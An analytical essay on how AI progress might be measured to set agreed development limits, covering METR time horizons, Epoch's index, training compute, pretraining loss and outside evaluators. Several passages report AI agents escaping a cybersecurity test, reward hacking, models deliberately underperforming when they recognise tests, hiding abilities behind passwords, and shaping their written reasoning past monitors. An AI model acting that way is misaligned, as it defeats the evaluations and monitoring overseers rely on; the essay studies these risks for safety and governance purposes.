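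Kwa and colleagues plotted horizons against release dates and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that people have shared the chart constantly, often to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce.

METR is more confident in the trend than in any single model's time horizon. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the test suite to 228 tasks and repaired or dropped tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The revision raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered a late-2023 version of GPT-4's from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed. The estimated time for horizons to double, based on models since 2023, fell from 165 days to 131.

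In November 2026, ErnestScribbler's outside check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating the human times as exact and reached a similar view. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people remains untested. If it did, the doubling time could be wrong as well.

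A model's time horizon also depends on whose time METR measures. Kwa and colleagues found that, on some jobs from METR's own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a new freelancer than by an experienced employee.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI compares models without timing anyone. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. It uses item response theory, a method that exam designers developed to compare people who have answered different questions. The formula is:

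score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the model scores 50%. The discrimination α describes how sharply scores rise around that point. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a discrimination of 0.1, a model at 130 scores 27%, one at 150 scores 73% and one at 160 scores 88%. If the discrimination were 0.3, the models at 130 and 150 would score 5% and 95%. Such a benchmark separates models near 140 very well but is almost useless for models far from it.

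Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations together, choosing the values that best reproduce the whole table of scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both tests. The index can therefore continue after old benchmarks become too easy, as long as enough models take both old and new ones.

The zero point and unit size of Epoch's capability scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains that Epoch anchors the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A time horizon at least has a unit that people understand.

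### Why equal steps on a scale are not equal gains

Both measures rank models reasonably well, but neither can show how much better one model is than another, because no known rule converts an extra hour or index point into a fixed amount of capability.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had one of about 12 hours. That release added more hours to the horizon than all earlier AI progress combined, but it added 1.2 doublings, compared with 6.5 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. The data do not favour either way of counting. Increases by the same multiple also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are all nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes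 to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The ECI's spacing between models comes from the logistic curve, which makes the step from 27% to 50% as large as the step from 50% to 73% on every benchmark. A different S-shaped curve could match the scores about as well but would space the models differently. The choice of benchmarks also affects the spacing. Benchmark designers write questions that separate the current models from each other, so a change in test design can look like a change in the speed of AI progress.

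The same problem affects claims that AI progress has sped up. Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Models that reason at length before answering improved two to three times as fast as the others. But all three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measures would be.

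An agreement to develop AI at half speed would therefore need to specify which measure of progress to halve. If the best model's time horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach about 400 hours after a year. Halving the number of doublings would bring it to about 127 hours instead, while halving the number of hours added would bring it to about 220. The parties could agree on one measure, much as the parties to a wage contract pick an inflation index, but they shouldn't assume that equal increases in that measure carry equal risk.

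### Where the instruments stand

By 2026 the best models had nearly saturated METR's tests. A test is saturated when a model completes nearly all of it, and its results can then no longer separate a strong model from a much stronger one. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with an interval of roughly 8.5 to 55 hours, which covers almost ten months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

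The logistic fit explains why. Suppose a model completes all nine attempts at each of the two shorter lengths in the example above, eight of nine at four hours and six of nine at 16 hours. The fitted horizon is about 25 hours, which is longer than any task in the test. One more success at 16 hours would raise it to about 45 hours. The human times for the longest tasks were also mostly guesses, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 suite.

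Timing more people is expensive. Two attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, or $960,000 at an illustrative specialist rate of $300 an hour. If about half the attempts fail, as they did on METR's longer tasks, getting two successful attempts at each task could cost nearly twice as much, not including the cost of designing the tasks. The work also takes months, and by then the new tasks may also be too easy for the models.

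Developers have the same problem with their own tests. Claude Opus 4.6 scored so highly on Anthropic's automated tests that the company could not use them to rule out the next danger level for AI research. Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully do the job of an entry-level remote colleague, and they said no. They may well have been right, but a rival developer has less reason to trust a staff survey than a test it could rerun.

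Kinniment and colleagues presented METR's response in November 2026, a suite with much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January 2026, Cotra had guessed that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of it being more than about 40.

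Models did worse where the work needed judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two kinds of task are a small sample, and the researchers' verdict doesn't show how close the designs came to being useful. But choosing what to test is a large part of research, so the result matters to anyone who expects AI to take over research soon.

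Other evidence also suggests that high benchmark scores overstate performance at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published for their internal work. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's.

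Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from ECI scores, so these ratios include whatever error that conversion adds. METR's own results still give reason to expect a large gap. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make work messy, such as unclear goals or a need to coordinate with others. Each extra feature lowered success by about 8 percentage points. METR's tasks averaged 3.2 of these features, while writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. However, models were improving about as fast on METR's messier tasks as on its tidier ones. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would imply. If that continues, a limit based on benchmark scores would take effect well before models could do the work it was meant to prevent.

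### Scores that are too high

A model may score well on a test without having the skill if the questions or solutions were in its training data, a problem evaluators call contamination. METR therefore keeps most of its tasks private, and for open-weight models it looks for hosting companies that will not store any of the data. Keeping tasks private makes the results harder for outsiders to check, so the parties to an agreement would have to trust whoever holds the tasks. The parties could also write new questions for each round of testing, but that would be more expensive.

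Reward hacking also raises scores. When OpenAI agents broke out of their cybersecurity test, a high score would have been a poor measure of the skill being tested, but the escape was good evidence of another dangerous ability. Evaluators who only counted successes would have missed this, so they have to examine what models did.

Training to the test is harder to remove. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Without cheating, a developer can train a model on thousands of problems that resemble a benchmark, and the model will improve more on the benchmark than on the wider ability it was meant to represent.

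Epoch's fourth measure may show this effect. It uses WeirdML V2, a set of machine learning problems in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused on this kind of work, and progress on it did not accelerate. Epoch cautions that it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models appeared, so it could have missed a change. Even so, evaluators have good reason to keep and rotate some tests that no developer is targeting.

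Developers now want high scores on capability tests because high scores attract customers. But if a limit on capability forced them to stop work after a high score, they would benefit from low scores.

### Scores that are too low

A model can fail a task it can do because the evaluator gave it poor tools, unclear instructions or too little time. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. METR saw a small effect of this kind by accident when it moved to new testing software. On the same tasks, o3's time horizon fell from 94 minutes with the old software to 78 with the new, and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. Both models succeeded significantly more often with the old software. When METR reran both models on its larger set of tasks, the difference almost disappeared.

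Both set-ups were competent and came from the same organisation, so they are a poor guide to how much a rushed evaluator might miss. Users may also find better methods months after a model's release. To miss less, evaluators try several scaffolds, check whether runs ended because they reached a limit, and raise the limit to see whether scores keep rising. If they do, the result is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on good examples of the task, but for most closed models they need the developer's help to do this well.

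The model itself may also underperform. Somebody could train or instruct it to do badly on certain subjects, or it could have picked up a goal in training that a low score would serve. Either way, it would need some cue for when to hold back. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could provide one. Tests often look artificial, with unusually complete instructions and no sign of an ordinary user. A model that recognises a test may instead try harder, but in both cases its behaviour in the test may differ from its behaviour in use.

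Suppose a model can complete 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, but recognises 80% of them as tests and deliberately fails those. It will score 12%. This error is not random, so repeating the test will only give a more precise estimate of 12%, and the evaluator needs a different kind of evidence.

The pattern of a model's failures can suggest that its test scores understate its abilities. Kwa and colleagues found that models tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between models. A model that fails at dangerous chemistry but does well on ordinary chemistry of the same difficulty should therefore be investigated. The gap may have an innocent explanation, since some developers deliberately leave dangerous material out of training. This check would also miss a model that underperformed evenly on everything.

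Fine-tuning is a more direct check. Researchers have trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, and then tried to recover the ability without it. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough. This is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves and knew what to look for. Hidden abilities that arise in some other way might be harder to recover, and evaluators have no demonstrations to train on for a task that no person can do.

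Evaluators also make tests more realistic and check the model's written reasoning and internal activity for signs that it suspects a test. Each method has limits. The written reasoning may leave out what influenced the model's answer, and a realistic test is useful only until models learn to recognise it.

### What a low score can support

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, provided the evaluators have ruled out leaked answers and cheating. The result may not carry over to messier work, but later failures do not disprove it. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, but poor tools, a short time limit, bad luck and deliberate underperformance also lower scores.

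A test with few runs can miss a model's ability by chance. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts has a 74% chance of failing all six of the runs METR gives it on a task. Someone who can try 50 times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, has a 92% chance of at least one success. For a cyberattack, where one success may be enough, the 92% figure is much closer to the real risk.

Low scores can still be evidence that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails easy tasks after a serious attempt at elicitation, including fine-tuning, it is very unlikely to succeed at much harder tasks that need the same skills. For example, a simple test would have been enough to show that GPT-2 could not run a research laboratory. This argument weakens as models get closer to the ability in question, which is when an agreement would depend on it most.

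Suppose several developers agree that they may keep training new models as long as none has a time horizon above 40 hours. They test every six months, and their method may reveal only half of a model's true horizon. With a doubling every 3.6 months, the true horizon can also grow about 3.2-fold between tests. To stay within the limit, the developers would have to stop when they measured a horizon of about 6 hours, which the best public models had passed by early 2026. With monthly tests, they could wait until they measured about 16 hours. More frequent testing therefore allows much more development under the same limit, but someone has to pay for the extra tests, and a test suite that is unreliable above 16 hours is barely adequate even for monthly testing.

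Such an agreement would also have to decide who has the burden of proof. If a developer may continue until somebody proves that its model is dangerous, weak testing benefits the developer. The parties could instead require the developer to show that evaluators had good tools, enough time and the ability to fine-tune the model. They could also compare the limit with the top of the uncertainty interval instead of the middle, which for Mythos Preview would have meant using 55 hours instead of 16. They should count a saturated test as an unknown result, not a pass. These rules would raise the false-alarm rate, because honest developers would sometimes have to stop when they didn't need to, and false alarms make agreements harder to sustain. This is one reason to look for limits on quantities that a model cannot influence by performing badly, such as training compute.

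## Setting limits by training compute or pretraining loss

A limit on test scores takes effect only after a developer has built a model. Rival developers would prefer to base a common limit on a number that they can measure before a model does any harm and that means the same thing at every company. Outsiders should also be able to check the number, and a developer should not be able to change it easily. The two main candidates are training compute and pretraining loss.

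### Counting training compute

An auditor can estimate training compute from a model's design or from the hardware. For each token of training text (a word or part of a word), a computer does about six operations per parameter: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Suppose a developer declares that a model with 500 billion parameters learned from 30 trillion tokens. Training it would take about 6 × (5×10^11) × (3×10^13) = 9×10^25 operations. If the developer's records show 25,000 chips running for 100 days at 40% of a maximum speed of 10^15 operations a second, the hardware estimate is 8.6×10^25. When estimates from separate records agree this closely, the declaration is probably honest. Reinforcement learning adds to the total and is harder to estimate from the design, because the model spends much of that stage writing attempts of varying length.

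Lawmakers adopted training compute largely because developers can estimate it before a training run starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. In the early 2020s, the models with the most training compute were also generally the most capable, and a high threshold exempted universities and small companies, which could not afford such runs. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10^26, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A developer that crosses any of these thresholds takes on duties, such as publishing a safety framework, but may carry on training.

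A developer can also keep its reported training compute low without lying. It can have a large older model write good training text for a smaller new one, or let the finished model reason for longer on each question. Unless the rule says otherwise, the compute used for either doesn't count towards the new model's total.

### How a compute threshold ages

Better data, model designs and training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues put the saving at about sixfold a year. At that rate a fixed threshold soon means something different:

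| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed for the same capability | 10^26 | 1.7×10^25 | 2.8×10^24 |
| What a run of 10^26 operations would have taken with the original methods | 10^26 | 6×10^26 | 3.6×10^27 |

The parties could agree to lower the limit every year, but they would have to know by how much. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and newer model designs cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That rate may well be too low for frontier models. The largest of these runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the legal threshold, and the experiment left out reinforcement learning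 and anything companies keep secret. If the parties lowered their limit 1.9-fold a year and the true figure was sixfold, after two years they would be allowing models equivalent to about ten times as much compute as they intended.

The problem already existed by December 2026. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). His fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish added that many had used far fewer. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any single run, even if nothing restrained its research.

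Since June 2026, Anthropic has urged lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations. If progress is sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of it. Repeated cuts would also bring many more developers under the rule and make violations easier to hide, because smaller runs need fewer chips. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 29,000 of the chips in the example above for 100 days, while a run of 2.8×10^24 takes about 800 for the same period.

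Compute still matters a great deal to AI research because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource. But the link between a model's capability and the size of the run that produced it has weakened. Limits on a company's total research compute avoid this particular problem.

### What pretraining loss measures

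To measure loss, an evaluator gives a model text it has not trained on and records the probability p that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss L is the average of −ln p over all N tokens:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p

Pretraining loss is measured in nats. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 90%, 50%, 50% and 10%, its loss is 0.95 and its perplexity is 2.6. On average, it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.6 equally likely tokens.

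A better predictor is also a better compressor, because a program can store a text in less space if it can guess most of what comes next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes from predicting and compressing text, and that the many other techniques developers use mostly put that intelligence to use. He wants developers to adopt loss as a shared measure.

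Loss has some advantages as a basis for limits. It sums up a wide range of abilities in one number, it saturates more slowly than benchmarks, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage that may introduce dangerous behaviour. It may also give warning of abilities that nobody is testing for. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are in nats, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and the mathematics model about 47%.

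According to Pachocki, models began to benefit from reasoning step by step at around GPT-4's level, and transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged below a loss of 0.8. But he matched these abilities to losses after they had appeared. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, pointed out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Choosing a limit in advance therefore involves a lot of guesswork about what models beyond it could do.

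### Common limits tied to safety milestones

Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects today's methods of checking a model's behaviour to work less well, and models to recognise more often when they are being tested or trained. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the resulting proposal. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it before reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone could be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The industry would then set the next limit in the same way. Pachocki also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and how to attack the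 safety arguments made for them, before anyone first uses them.

Abu-Fadel (2026) notes in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* that Pachocki named neither a threshold nor a required milestone, and that nobody has said who would check compliance. OpenAI researchers told early critics that the post was not meant as a specific proposal. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, also called for agreed limits, with safeguards in place before each step up.

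The parties would need to measure the milestone as carefully as the loss. Suppose they required a new monitor to catch at least 95% of sabotage attempts. To show this with 95% confidence, evaluators could plant 59 attempts in realistic work and check that the monitor caught them all. If it missed one, they would need to plant more. Even a perfect result would apply only to the kinds of sabotage they had thought to plant, and only to models about as capable as the ones they used. A model beyond the limit would be more capable, and nobody could test the monitor on it without crossing the limit. The parties might allow one developer to train such a model in isolation to test the monitor, but the others would have to trust that developer not to use the model for anything else.

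### Reading OpenAI's curve

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same held-out code from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the results for METR by fitting two straight lines to loss against release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

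This difference matters for any limit near 0.70. OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. At the new rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the old rate, it would take 17 months to reach 0.70 and 28 to reach 0.68. Developers may therefore have only until early 2027 to agree on a milestone if the new rate holds, or until 2028 or 2029 if progress returns to the old rate.

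The steeper line may be unreliable. It rests on less than a year of releases, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. The blog doubts this but does not rule it out.

OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for the change. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If the new tokens were 3% longer on this code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.878 with the old tokens. OpenAI would then have made more progress before 2026 than the chart shows, and the later acceleration would be smaller. But a tokenizer change in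 2024 could not by itself have caused a bend in 2026.

Even if the bend is real, it may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the simplest explanation is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. Brockman described a model from around March 2026 in much the same terms. If this explanation is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog of research.

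Anthropic's curve offers a partial check, since a different company measured it on different data. 机器之心 lists a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an internal model in November. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year between the first two models and 0.043 a year between the last two. So Anthropic's progress also sped up, but only about twofold, which is consistent with part of OpenAI's jump being specific to OpenAI. The comparison is rough because it uses only three models, the last of which is unreleased.

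METR also found that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had not accelerated nearly as much. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer outputs. A model that predicts each token better may gain less from extra reasoning, so its final scores would improve more slowly than its loss. If the hypothesis is right, a given fall in loss will not always bring the same gain in capability.

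### Comparing losses between companies

Anthropic's 0.225 and OpenAI's 0.732 cannot be compared, because the companies used different text and different units. Even on identical text, loss per token depends on how long the tokens are. An evaluator can correct for this by converting the loss to bits per byte of text:

bits per byte = loss in nats per token / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

Suppose model A has a loss of 1.8 nats per token and its tokens average 4.5 bytes, while model B has a loss of 1.5 nats per token and its tokens average 3.5 bytes. Model A's loss is then 1.8 / (0.693 × 4.5) = 0.577 bits per byte, and model B's is 1.5 / (0.693 × 3.5) = 0.618. Model B is the worse predictor despite its lower loss per token, so a rule that stopped any model below 1.6 nats per token would stop B and allow the better predictor, A.

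Davidmanheim says this is already a problem, because Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's and so have a lower loss per token. Without an adjustment, Anthropic's models would look much closer to the limit. OpenAI researchers answered that the adjustment is easy. The arithmetic is easy, but part of Davidmanheim's complaint is that when one company chooses the measure, its rivals have to explain why they need an exception.

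The choice of text is harder to correct for. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that model C has a loss of 0.50 bits per byte on code and 0.80 on prose, while model D has 0.60 and 0.65. C has the lower loss on a test that is 80% code (0.56 against 0.61), but D has the lower loss on one that is 80% prose (0.64 against 0.74). Patel and Han faced this problem because their models had trained on different datasets. They considered loss on any fixed text an unfair comparison, so they used multiple-choice tests instead. Developers choosing a shared dataset would each have a reason to prefer text that their own model predicted badly.

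### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and agrees that developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight. He also calls loss an excellent research tool, but he has three objections to basing a limit on it.

One is that loss does not register what a model learns in reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The last column below gives the scores from the public version, taken from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*:

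| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

("Claude 3.6" is a common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The OpenAI and Claude losses are in different units.) The two indices agree closely enough that Anthropic's choice of benchmarks cannot explain the pattern. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was clearly more capable. Loss also doesn't convert to capability at a stable rate. OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 while loss fell by 0.002, then 27 points between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra while it fell by 0.141. Kaplan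 concludes that a low loss sets a minimum for a model's capability but no maximum.

He also argues that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, train partly for some other objective, or keep the model unfamiliar with the test's format. These changes need not harm the final model after reinforcement learning. Customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, so a bad figure would do the developer almost no harm. But a developer could get a low score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about its results.

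A developer could evade a loss limit with very little tampering. Suppose one token in every thousand is a rare symbol, and the developer trains its model to assign that symbol a probability 22,000 times too low. The loss on each occurrence rises by ln 22,000, or about 10 nats, so the average loss rises by 0.01. If the limit forbids losses below 0.70, a model at 0.695 would then measure 0.705 and pass, and almost no user would notice the change. An auditor who looked at the loss on each token separately would catch this trick immediately, but would need access to those figures, and subtler tricks would be harder to spot.

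Kaplan's point about customers is weaker for internal models. The models most likely to speed up AI research may have no customers, so a developer could report their scores from a poor set-up without losing sales. Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most alternatives, unless a developer deliberately sabotages its results on a known dataset.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers to build models in a more dangerous way, by pretraining smaller models and then applying much more reinforcement learning. They might also move some ordinary text prediction into that stage to get around the limit. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks with graders. If a grader rewards the wrong thing, heavy training teaches the model to pursue high scores at the expense of what its developer wants.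 Kaplan links some recent incidents to faulty environments.

As evidence, Kaplan cites an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training at about the same time. From smallest to largest, they scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, which fits his argument but does little to establish it. Kaplan acknowledges that the largest model, Fable 5.2, was also the most aware of being tested, which may explain part of its good score. Results for four models from one company also can't show what would happen if developers used far more reinforcement learning on weaker pretrained models.

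OpenAI is concerned about the opposite risk. As pretraining loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this, and says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked. But he expects better pretraining to improve the monitoring models too, and thinks it would be riskier to cap pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning uncapped. The two companies are weighing reduced visibility into models' reasoning against a greater chance of bad behaviour, and neither has measured both on the same models.

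### Whether an imperfect limit would still help

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, accept most of these problems but still support a limit. They consider a simple rule under which nobody trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months.

Larsen and colleagues think the comparison problem is manageable, because a competent third party could assemble a shared dataset fairly easily. They worry more about developers gaming the measure. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity, because it would give some tokens a probability of zero. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out any prediction ability its developer had suppressed. It may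 also be unclear what counts as gaming, since a developer might have good technical reasons to switch to predicting several tokens at once, and the old measure would then no longer apply cleanly. They expect auditors to notice the worst abuses and the parties to improve the standard over time.

They reply that the rule's gap on reinforcement learning makes it incomplete, not harmful. But the gap could be very large. They think developers could plausibly get from today's pretrained models to a superhuman AI researcher through post-training alone, and that this researcher could then build smarter systems despite the limit. A lasting slowdown would therefore also need other measures. They also consider whether a loss limit would crowd out better rules, but think a first real standard is more likely to make the next one easier to adopt.

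Their main reservation is overhang, unused capacity for progress that builds up under a limit and can be released quickly when the limit ends. Researchers could keep discovering better training methods while the limit stopped them from building a stronger model. Another country might steal those methods, or a developer might abandon the agreement and use them all at once.

Suppose developers observe a limit for a year, keeping the same chips while their methods become six times as efficient. When the limit ends, their next model will be as capable as one trained with six times the compute using the old methods, and finishing it will return them to their original path. They will have had a year without the stronger model, but will then face a year's progress in one step. If the agreement also slowed research so that efficiency only doubled, that step would equal less than five months of normal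 progress, and more than seven months of the delay would last.

Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates some kind of overhang. If companies move chips from research to serving customers, they can move them back. If they wait before using a finished model, its capabilities are ready the moment the wait ends. They think an overhang makes a limit harmful overall only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. Developers might also lift the limit gradually, or never lift it. This argument depends on someone making good use of the extra time, and on security holding while unused methods accumulate.

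Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, is less willing to accept a limit on models. He thinks models are fundamentally the wrong thing to limit because research would continue, and if China stole the accumulated methods, the US would probably end its slowdown abruptly. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is. That would be a serious problem for Pachocki's milestones, since developers might never reach one they should trust.

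### What each side would combine

Nobody in this debate wants to rely on loss alone. Pachocki includes other measurements but doesn't specify them. Larsen and colleagues would add limits on progress in training methods, with a third party to judge compliance. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track general capability after all training, the model's ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how far people remain involved. He also supports a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for research, so that evaluators have time to test it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would give similar weight to AI's share of research work and to progress in monitoring.

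How the parties combine the measures matters as much as which ones they choose. With a loss limit of 0.89 and an index limit of 145, a rule triggered by crossing either limit would have covered both GPT-4.5 and o3, while a rule that required crossing both would have covered neither model. The either-or rule is safer but produces more false alarms. If each of Kaplan's four measures had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm every quarter, the chance of at least one in a given quarter would be 19%. If any alarm ended cooperation, the patient rivals in the repeated prisoner's dilemma would need to detect 48% of cheating instead of 21%. The parties would therefore do better to confirm a first crossing before acting on it.

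Any of these rules must also cover unreleased models. In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best model it had released. OpenAI's unreleased model also had a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra. Nobody can measure a model's pretraining loss from the finished product, so Kaplan wants to rely on embedded evaluators, which Anthropic and now OpenAI have promised.

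## Giving outside evaluators access and judging their findings

Outsiders, such as rivals and governments, cannot see a developer's unreleased models, training records or forecasts, so they have to rely on the company's word or on somebody the company has let in. Some developers now embed evaluators, who work inside the company for weeks or months with much the same access as employees. How far outsiders should trust the findings depends on who the evaluators are, what the company showed them and what it let them publish.

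### Who tests frontier AI

Developers do most of the testing. They have access to each model first, know best how to get good performance out of it, and can compare it with internal models nobody else has seen. They publish some results in system cards, which accompany new models, and in risk reports, where they argue that the remaining danger is acceptable. But they choose the tests and decide which results to release.

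Nonprofits such as METR test models before release, review risk reports and investigate incidents. METR's *Updates* also lists two three-week exercises, published in 2026, in which testers attacked the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. A METR employee carried out the exercise at Anthropic, and someone from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, joined METR for the one at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses. Companies also hire commercial firms. After its agents escaped from a test in July 2026, OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike, and Anthropic is working with the consultancy Accenture.

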